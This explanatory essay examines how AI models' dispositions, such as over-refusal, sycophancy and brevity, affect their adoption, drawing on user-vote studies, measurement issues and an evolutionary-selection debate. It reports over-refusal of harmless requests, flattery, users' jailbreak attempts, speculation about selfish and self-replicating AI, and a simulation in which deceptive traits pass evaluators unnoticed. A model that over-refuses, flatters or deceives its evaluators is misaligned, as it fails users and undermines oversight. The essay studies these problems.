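# How an AI model's values and behaviour affect its adoption when people choose which models to use

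## What does it mean for a model's dispositions to affect its adoption?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Companies sell access to these models as chat assistants and as components for other software. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which compete with many others, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Rival models often do the same jobs about equally well but behave differently. One may decline a question about drug doses that another answers, praise a business plan that another criticises, or write three paragraphs where another writes a line. People, firms, governments and platforms choose among these models, so these differences can affect how much each one is used.

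A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing, flattering, hedging or writing at length. Capability is how well a model can do a task when it attempts it. Adoption is how much people use a model, by a stated measure such as weekly users or money spent. Market share is one model's portion of the total on that measure.

A disposition affects adoption if changing it, while capability, price and availability stay the same, would change how much people use the model. The effect has to happen through somebody's decision, and each causal route is called a channel. For example, an assistant may over-refuse, meaning that it declines harmless requests. If this annoys a user enough that she switches to a rival and stays there, over-refusal has reduced the assistant's adoption. If she never notices the refusals, or notices but stays because years of her work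 are stored in the assistant, they don't affect her use of it.

### Disposition and capability

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, their word for a disposition, as what it tends to do. Their battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to narcissism.

The two also bear on success differently. More capability does not make a model worse at a task, but a disposition can be too weak or too strong, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned that into a formula. They place a model at a point θ on a scale, for instance from reckless (−3) to very cautious (+3), and give each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. The probability of success is then

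P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how steep the edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. The factor containing b_l shrinks when the model has too little of the tendency, and the factor containing b_u shrinks when it has too much, so the curve rises and then falls. If the upper limit b_u goes to infinity, the curve becomes the standard one for capability, which only rises.

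Romero and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than a model that takes the 50% chance. The researchers prompted models from six families towards one extreme or the other, and found that a model's position estimated on one set of questions predicted its behaviour on new ones. Dispositions do not matter everywhere, though. Adding them improved predictions for ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge, on question sets where half the items had no answer in the accompanying text.

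The behaviour that attracts the most users may not produce the best results. If buyers rewarded only success at the task, adoption would be highest at a moderate level of a trait like caution, and one developer could lose customers because its model was too cautious while another lost them because its model was not cautious enough. But buyers may also reward other things. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, could make a model more popular while making its advice worse.

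Users often can't tell whether a model's behaviour reflects its dispositions or its capabilities. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. The clearest case is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. The model answers a request it would ordinarily decline, though nobody has taught it anything new, so the usual refusal came from a disposition rather than a lack of capability.

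Most people who receive a refusal will not run that check, and the wording may mislead them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, puts "I can't help with that" in the same class as "I won't write that", and includes implicit refusals, where the reader has to infer that the model has declined. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) labels more than 8,600 real examples and sets out 16 categories of refusal, covering both things the model is unable to do and things it ought not to do. A user who reads "I can't" may mistake a rule for a lack of skill, tell a pollster that the assistant isn't clever enough, and stop using it. The poll would then record a complaint about capability that was actually caused by the model's dispositions.

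Brevity is a harder case, because a model that writes less may also reason less. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This is one company's account of one evaluation, but it shows how a limit on length can reduce quality. Brevity is only a matter of style if the model didn't need the missing words to reach the answer, and asking again with room for a longer reply usually shows whether it did.

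### Model, product, company, country

When people explain why they like an assistant or have dropped it, they tend not to distinguish between the model's behaviour, the product around it, the conduct of the company and the country it comes from.

Strictly, the model is the trained parameters and the function they compute. Harding and Sharadin treat the rest as background conditions, including the filters on inputs and outputs and the system prompt, which is the instructions a company places before the user's first message. They concede that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that any feature that stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. For someone who only uses the ChatGPT app, all of this stays fixed, so the product and the model are in practice the same thing. Developers use something different, because they reach the model through an API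 (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model directly.

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and most of them never changed the setting back. The models on offer were the same, and Anthropic says the change did not affect the API, so anyone who left over it was reacting to a product decision rather than a change in the models.

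Moderation also differs between the API and the web page. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive prompts to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both routes in October 2025, and asked several judges which answer in each pair held back more. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, picked the web answer in 18% of pairs for both systems, and the API answer in 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Two of the co-authors, judging together, saw far fewer differences. They picked the web answer in 6% of Gemini pairs and 3% of ChatGPT pairs, picked the API answer in 4% and 1%, and rated the rest equal. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the web answer in 78% of the ChatGPT pairs. All three judges found that the web answers held back more often, so the direction is fairly believable. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because the judges agreed only weakly with one another and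 the co-authors' gap of two prompts in a hundred could be chance. Length differed too, with Gemini writing 34% more through the API and ChatGPT writing 98% more on the web.

A larger audit, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), gave identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. It tested for flattery using posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses the moral position. A model that sides with the poster both times is flattering. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the chat window, and the fast setting of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points better, so consumers got more flattering answers than an API test would suggest. Adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' system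 prompts narrowed the general gap between the API and the chat window only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model the chat window uses, so some of the gap may come from different models.

Models can behave differently through the API than in the chat window, and which of the two looks worse varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat window. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility through the API. A score obtained through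 the API is therefore weak evidence about what consumers experienced, and linking such scores to consumer market share risks attributing people's choices to behaviour they never saw.

Company conduct is what a firm does outside the conversation, such as whom it sells to, what its executives say and how it handles customers' data. Customers can leave over any of this even if the model's answers stay the same. Country of origin can also affect adoption regardless of what the model writes. For example, a ministry may bar a model because of the laws its maker must follow.

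A model's country of origin doesn't determine what it writes either. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". On the subjective questions, Mistral (French), Qwen (Chinese) and Claude (American) all leaned towards the Global South, whereas an earlier audit of a small OpenAI model had found a lean towards the rich countries of the Global North. The researchers also varied the task, from a bare question to a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and the choices shifted significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. So when we define a disposition as stable, we have to mean stable for a given kind of task.

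### Who chooses, and what they can see

Five kinds of chooser matter, and they see different parts of a model's behaviour before they commit.

| Chooser | What they pick | What they can see beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | A chat assistant | Tone and length within a few free messages; refusals and political slant only on topics they raise, or second-hand through friends, screenshots and news |
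| Developers | A model to build into software | Replies to their own test prompts, and published scores |
| Corporate buyers | A licence for staff, or a model that talks to customers | Vendors' documents, published scores, a pilot with some employees |
| Governments | Tools for officials, and rules on what others may use | Answers to tender questions and any tests they demand; company and country show more plainly than behaviour |
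| Platforms, such as app stores, cloud marketplaces and coding tools | Which models other people get to choose from | Developers' declarations, complaints and reviews; usage records once the model is on offer |

Economists call a product an experience good if people can judge its qualities only by using it, and most of a model's dispositions are qualities of this kind. Users notice wordiness immediately, but they discover over-refusal only when the model declines a harmless request. They may never notice flattery, because a user who enjoys agreement can mistake it for good judgement.

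Published scores fill part of the gap, but a ranking based on API scores may not hold for the chat product a buyer gives to staff. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between how systems ranked through the API and how they ranked in the chat window. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 scored higher than GPT 5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%). Some features exist only in the chat product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's health functions, which can draw on a user's medical records and which no one can reproduce through the API.

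Developers can test a model before they buy access to it, but its behaviour may change afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues queried the same API endpoint two months apart and got the opposite behaviour. Developers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company may also be served an altered copy, such as a compressed one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines this problem.

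### Measures of adoption

Companies announce weekly users more readily than any other figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million, and Wang and colleagues cite more than 900 million for 2026. The count gives equal weight to a person who asked one question and a person who worked with the assistant all week. It also doesn't show multihoming, the use of several competing assistants at once. A user who moves nine-tenths of her questions to a rival still counts as a weekly user of both. The count may leave out people who use a model inside another company's software.

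App downloads respond to news within days, so they are useful for identifying when people reacted. They are a poor measure of the size of the reaction, because they count people trying the app but miss web use, deletions and people who already had it. Downloads of open-weight models are an even poorer measure of use, since one copy of the files can serve many people or none.

Companies count and bill the use of models in tokens, units of text that are each about three-quarters of an English word. Token counts measure volume, so they suit developers, whose software may send requests all day without a person present. But a model's disposition to give long answers can inflate its count. If one model uses 600 tokens for an answer that a rival gives in 300, its count is double even when both have the same customers asking the same questions. The public figures also tend to come from services that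 pass developers' requests on to many models, and they cover only the traffic of those services.

Measuring adoption by spending reflects more closely what keeps a developer in business, but it leaves out free users and anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines. It also mixes quantity with price, so revenue can fall after a price cut even as use rises. Annual contracts add a delay, since a firm that became dissatisfied with a model in March may still be paying for it in December.

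The measures also give different weight to different groups of users. An OpenAI analysis from September 2025, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, found that 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work, so counts of weekly users mostly reflect personal use. Tokens and spending lean towards firms and developers. A warmer, chattier assistant could therefore gain on one measure and lose on another.

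### A ladder of evidence

Claims that a disposition affected adoption rest on very different kinds of evidence. These can be arranged in five steps, from what people say towards what happens in the market, with flattery as the example throughout.

1. Stated opinion. People tell a pollster that they dislike flattering assistants. Saying so costs nothing, and many respondents will not have compared two assistants.
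2. Choice between two answers. People see two replies to the same prompt, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and pick one. The choice is real, but it concerns a single reply and the chooser gives up nothing. Some studies add prices and brands and fit a discrete choice model, a statistical model that infers how much people value each feature from the options they pick.
3. Stated intention to return. After a conversation or a few weeks of use, people say whether they would use the assistant again. The answer draws on experience, yet intentions are easy to state and habits are hard to change.
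4. Randomised product test of actual return. A company assigns users by lot to a flattering or a plainer version of the same product and counts who comes back. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a reliable difference in return is the effect of the version. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a major assistant. It also leaves open where the lost users went, to a rival or back to doing without.
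5. Change in share against a comparison group. Researchers take a moment when one model became more flattering, and compare the change in its market share with the change in a group that the event did not reach, such as the same product in a country where the update came later. Here the outcome is adoption itself. The weakness is coincidence, because a rival's new release in the same week can produce the same movement.

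Different kinds of evidence about adoption can conflict. A person may tell a pollster that she dislikes flattery, choose a flattering reply over a plain one in a side-by-side comparison, and a month later have moved to an assistant that catches her mistakes. Her departure is better evidence about adoption than either earlier answer. A randomised test is stronger evidence of what caused a change in adoption than a comparison of market shares, because only the test rules out other events that month as the cause.

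## How do individual choices add up to a change in market share?

When one user leaves an assistant over a refusal, its market share barely changes. A rough estimate of a disposition's total effect multiplies three quantities:

Δs ≈ E · C · M

Here Δs is the change in the model's market share. E, the exposure, is the fraction of all users in the market who encounter the behaviour, in their own conversations or through a friend's screenshot. C is the average change in those users' probability of choosing the model, which is negative if the behaviour puts them off. M is the fraction of those users who are free to switch models, meaning that no contract, employer or store of past work keeps them on their current one.

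As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 40% of the market and one in ten of its users runs into an over-refusal in a given month, so 4% of the market's users are affected (E = 0.04). The refusal lowers their chance of choosing the assistant by 20 percentage points, and three in ten of them are free to switch. The assistant loses 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0024 of the market, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Because the factors are multiplied, an assistant could annoy almost all its users and still lose very few if hardly any were free to leave.

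Small losses can add up. If the same thing happened to another tenth of its users every month, the assistant would lose about 7% of its users in a year, and its share would fall from 40% to roughly 37%. This probably overstates the loss, because the users who find it easiest to leave go first and M falls among those who remain.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer if the people who meet the behaviour are more able to move than other users. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's users are developers, and 30% of them meet a refusal and 70% could move. Among everyone else, 5% meet a refusal and 20% could move. The overall averages are still 10% and 30%, but the assistant now loses 1% of its users a month instead of 0.6%. C is also an average, so it can hide opposite reactions. If half the people who notice a warmer tone like it and the other half dislike it equally, C is zero, and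 the model's share stays the same even though the makeup of its user base changes.

### Switching and revision

The exposure formula concerns one model. The average behaviour that users meet across the whole market can change in two ways: users can move between models, or developers can alter the models people already use. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution, separates the two:

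ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + Avg(w · Δz) / W

Each model has a score z for some disposition, and Z is the average score, weighted by market share. The growth factor w is a model's use at the end of the period divided by its use at the start, and W is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when models with higher scores tend to grow faster. Both the covariance and the average in the second term use the starting shares as weights. The first term, called the selection term, is the change that comes from users moving between models. The second, called the revision term, is the change that comes from developers changing their models.

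The following numbers, also invented, show the equation at work on warmth, scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Share before | Growth factor | Share after | Warmth | Warmth if A's developer revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Average warmth, weighted by market share, starts at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. After users switch models, the new shares raise it by 0.021 to 0.431. If A's developer also raises A's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the average rises by another 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 to 0.521. The revision adds over four times as much as switching because it changes a model that 45% of the market already uses.

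Anthropic's brief limit on the length of Claude Code's replies was a small revision of this kind, since users got shorter answers without switching supplier.

The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the growth factors. If A lost users because it raised its prices, the selection term would still be 0.021. B and C grew equally fast although C is much warmer, which we wouldn't expect if users simply preferred more warmth. To show that warmth caused the change, a researcher would need a randomised test or a good comparison group.

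Conversely, users' preferences can matter even when the selection term is small. Suppose A's developer learns from a survey that people find its model cold, makes the model warmer before anybody leaves, and all three models then grow at the same rate. The selection term is zero, even though users' preferences caused the whole change. A model may also change for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a new law or a side effect of training. The equation can't distinguish these changes from ones made in response to users' preferences.

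It also has trouble with models from new companies, because they have no earlier score. An analyst must either treat such a model as a descendant of an existing one or add another term for arrivals.

### Natural selection or breeding?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how closely competition between AI models resembles evolution. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates. A market for AI models plausibly meets all three, since models behave differently, some gain users while others disappear, and a new version usually inherits much from the previous one.

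In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects the most successful AI agents to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, because selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines a selfish trait as any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, so an AI can have selfish traits without a selfish motive. It gives the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

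Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They argue that the conditions leave open who does the selecting, and that Hendrycks's prediction depends on the answer. Wild animals tend to be selfish because nobody chooses which of them reproduce, whereas dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. By that definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

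Boudry and Friederich add that companies borrow ideas from competitors and that engineers redesign systems in large steps. In biology, traits pass mostly from parent to offspring with small changes, so selection acts on stable lineages. In the terms of the Price equation, they are describing a market where the revision term is large and people direct the revisions.

Domestication does not guarantee that a system is safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select the most lethal AI. It can also happen without anyone intending the outcome. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection, to cover cases where people kept the animals they liked without planning a breed. Consumers choose AI assistants in much the same way. Someone who switches to a warmer assistant wants pleasant conversations and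 probably doesn't think about how her choice will affect what developers build next.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Their distinction closely resembles Boudry and Friederich's, but they find the comparison with domestic animals much less reassuring.

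Animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may weaken people's control over its reproduction. Developers are also not the only ones selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement or for evading filters.

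Boudry (2026) argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds through separate, often unconscious decisions. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that every AI lineage will converge on the same selfish type. He answers the worry about more intelligent AI by pointing to chess computers, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He grants that selecting for engagement can do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He still considers this breeding, because the companies chose the aim.

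On market share, the two sides agree that buyers and platforms can reward traits that make people use a product more without making it better for them. Boudry describes today's assistants as products of pressure from companies, regulators and consumers, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". The sides differ over who could stop a bad trait from spreading. Breeding is the better description of the main consumer assistants, since a single company runs every copy of each and can alter or withdraw the model. It fits open-weight models less well because, although Boudry is right that the people who modify them are human selectors, no developer can recall a version that others have already downloaded.

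*Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. It also cited studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, which would make an ecosystem scenario possible. *What Does AI Want?* (Boudry, 2026) conceded that selecting on outward behaviour carries some risk, but noted that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) pointed out that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, which is a practical problem for both sides.

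Boudry's argument about deception is less convincing, because a trait can spread without a motive behind it. He holds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its spread does not depend on how well it deceives. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that language models take their goals from users' prompts and lack an organism's drive to preserve itself. Both may be right about motives, but in Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), arithmetic agents changed under selection although nobody told them how the market paid. Boudry also writes that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, a model's future does depend on whether the developer notices the deception, and unnoticed deception is the most likely to survive.

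### A simulation of selection on what tests can see

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this problem with simulated models, each a collection of "beliefs" with two numbers attached to each belief. The alignment signal is how good the belief looks to an evaluator, and the true value is how much good or harm it does in the world. When the correlation between them, ρ, is 1, the signal predicts true value perfectly, and when ρ is 0, it gives no information about true value. A deceptive belief looks good to the evaluator but does harm.

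A test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness F is its average alignment signal over the questions. Models leave descendants in proportion to e^(βF), where β sets how strongly the test score counts. Harmful beliefs become rarer only if they also look bad on the test.

Eicher intends fitness to include commercial success, reasoning that high-scoring models attract more use and so have more descendants. But the simulation has no customers, prices or rival companies, so it bears on adoption only if we read the test as whatever buyers can see before they choose, and ρ as how well their impressions track what is good for them. ρ could be fairly low for an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge only by using it.

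Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which gives 25% at ρ = 0 and about 10% at ρ = 0.8. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. In the simplest version, where descendants are exact copies, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 34.7% to zero as ρ rose from 0 to 1, and average true value rose from about zero to 0.398. The test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so an observer who saw only the scores could not have told a harmful population from a beneficial one. Stronger selection mostly made populations settle faster and had little effect on where they ended up.

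A second version draws beliefs from three clusters (benign, neutral and deceptive). When the deceptive cluster made up a tenth of the starting pool, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster can also look good but do harm, and these count as deceptive in the final figure but not in the starting tenth.

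Eicher then added mutation, which randomly swaps some inherited beliefs for others, to represent fine-tuning and changes in training data. Under the strongest selection, the average test score reached 0.962, compared with 0.698 without mutation. As selection strengthened, the models did much better on the test, but their true value to the world fell slightly, from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest.

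Eicher's last set of runs compared remedies with a baseline. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Improving the evaluator's ability to see true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also reduced test scores by 0.101, so Eicher considers it commercially costly. Only combining both remedies with mutation raised true value (by 0.122) and cut the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) without lowering scores. Eicher concludes that all three measures improved significantly, but the reported statistical test found no significant change in fitness.

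These results depend on strong simplifications. The simulations assume that beliefs act independently, that each model has a fixed number of them, and that all evaluators judge alike, whereas real buyers want different things. Mutation is random, while developers usually revise a model with a goal in mind. Eicher did not fit any of the settings to real models, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that, in the simplest runs, scores stayed nearly the same whether the selected models did good or harm.

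## Do people leave assistants that refuse too much?

Users of chat assistants much prefer an answer to a refusal, and some end the conversation after being refused. There is far less evidence that they then switch to a rival assistant.

The clearest evidence on preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using only single-prompt conversations so that each vote was about the first answers alone.

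### Votes against refusals

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand. An answer was a refusal if the model did not attempt the task, and a disclaimer if it attempted the task but gave a warning. Each was ethical if the model cited law, morality or safety, or technical if it cited its own limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels and used it to sort the remaining answers. On a test set, it agreed with the hand labels 88% of the time. The hand-labelled sample came from comparisons containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the classifier may miss refusals that are only implied.

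| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Win rate | Loss rate | Win rate against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. In a regression that controlled for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4. An ethical disclaimer, where the model warned the user and then answered, lowered it by 7.3.

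Pasch suggests that people accept technical refusals as limits of the system but feel judged by ethical ones. That is plausible, but the two types of refusal also follow different requests. Someone who asks for the gold price may care less about the answer than someone who asks for a rude joke, so we can't use the votes to separate the effect of the stated reason from the effect of the request.

The penalty varied with the topic. OpenAI's moderation tool, a program that detects harmful text, flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The others included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. They did best on hate speech (17%, from only 41 prompts) and illicit activity (15%), and worst on sexual and violent content (5% each). Voters were somewhat more tolerant when the reason for refusing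 was obvious, but refusals still rarely won. Readers may also see refusals on political subjects as biased.

### From lost votes to lost share

The penalty for refusing is large, but refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds, which is close to the average Pasch found. Its overall win rate would be 0.97 × 36% + 0.03 × 8% = 35.2%, or 0.8 points lower than if it answered every prompt normally. The regression estimate of 37.5 points gives a loss of 1.1 points.

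Market share depends on how many people choose a model, but win rates are averaged over prompts, so they don't show whether refusals fall mostly on a few users. If a 3% refusal rate fell evenly on everyone, 95% of people who send 100 prompts a month would get at least one refusal, but they would still get about 97 answers. If a tenth of users wrote all the refused prompts, the model would refuse 30% of what those users asked. Its win rate would fall by 8 to 11 points among them and stay the same among everyone else. A rival that answered their requests would have a good chance of attracting them.

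In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied how refusals affect competition between AI models. They fitted a discrete choice model to Arena votes to estimate whether people write safe or risky prompts, and which AI model they think answers best given that either may refuse. They then calculated how moderation policies change market shares. They found that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger shares, but refuse more often than open ones. Weaker open models can therefore compete for risky prompts, which makes the market less concentrated. If a regulator required the same moderation from every model, the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

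The London School of Economics repository provides only the working paper's abstract, which gives no estimates. An invented example shows how the effect could arise. Suppose a proprietary model beats an open one on 70% of prompts when both answer, but on only 5% when it refuses and the open model answers. If a fifth of all prompts are risky and the proprietary model refuses half of those, it wins 70% of the safe prompts and 37.5% of the risky ones, or 63.5% overall. If a regulator then makes the open model refuse the same prompts, and voters split evenly between two refusals, the proprietary model wins 60% of the risky prompts and 68% overall without changing its own behaviour.

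The shares in Kireyev and Vitorino's work come from votes, so they are best read as estimates of what people would choose if switching took no money or effort. Arena visitors pay nothing and have no saved work to lose. They may also write more risky prompts than ordinary users, since many people visit the site to test models. Both differences would make refusals seem to affect market share more than they do.

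### Ending a conversation

Choosing between two answers is very different from cancelling a subscription. Someone might vote against a model for refusing to discuss lock-picking but keep paying for it because it writes good letters. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, partly addressed this difference by measuring whether people kept talking to a model after it refused.

People who write risky prompts are more likely to stop after one message whatever the reply, so some of the difference between conversations with and without a refusal would come from the prompts. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the fact that a model picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. In the GPT-4 Turbo logs, for example, ten conversations began with an identical request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin.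 The model refused nine times and answered once.

Kireyev tested whether users were more or less likely to send another message when a model's first reply was a refusal. The data were 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, gathered between 2023 and 2025 and drawn from two public collections. Another language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. Kireyev kept the prompts that scored above a low threshold on OpenAI's moderation tool, and adjusted for each prompt's content and score. Some models appeared in two sets of conversations, which gave 19 cases, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate.

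In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version, where 36% to 41% of users continued after an answer, and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Kireyev also found that the raw comparison could overstate the effect several times over. For Koala, an open chatbot, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 points after it, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample.

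Refusals by the same model can affect some users more than others. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered continuation by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample of riskier prompts. People who write risky prompts may expect refusals, but the study did not test this explanation.

The method assumes that chance decides which of two similar prompts the model refuses. If some feature that Kireyev did not measure affected both whether the model refused and whether people continued, the estimates would be biased. In six of the 13 cases, such a feature would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. When a second program labelled the refusals, the large effects remained, but some of the small ones were no longer statistically significant.

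These figures also become small when we include people who never met a refusal. In the ordinary GPT-4o traffic, the model refused a risky opening prompt in 540 of 14,848 conversations, or 3.6%. Multiplying that by the 7.6-point drop gives a fall of about 0.3 points in the share of all conversations that continued. This estimate leaves out refusals of prompts that the moderation tool classified as harmless, and the votes in Pasch's study suggest that people dislike those refusals more.

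People who end a conversation may also keep using the service. They could open a new conversation and try again, and Kireyev found that the same people often resubmitted nearly identical prompts. One of the two collections came from a site that offered OpenAI's models for free, so its users had no subscription to cancel. But people who continued were often unhappy. After a refusal, 58% of the non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals may have increased the number of follow-up messages, because persistent users kept retrying. So the measure can overstate how many people leave and understate how many are dissatisfied.

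The evidence on longer-term departures is indirect. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. To tell whether failures drive people away, we would also need to know how many people met a failure and stayed. Failures to make progress also include more than refusals.

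A randomised product test would show whether people leave assistants that refuse too much, but Kireyev points out that running one would mean deliberately answering risky requests, which is ethically difficult. Developers who build on another company's model usually can't run the test, because they can't adjust its refusals without switching models.

### Gentler ways to refuse

A company may be able to make its refusals less unpopular without changing its safety rules. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals won more votes, and an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate by 9 points. Refusals that engaged with the subject of the prompt also did better, though an increase of one standard deviation in similarity to the prompt raised the win rate by only 1.6 points.

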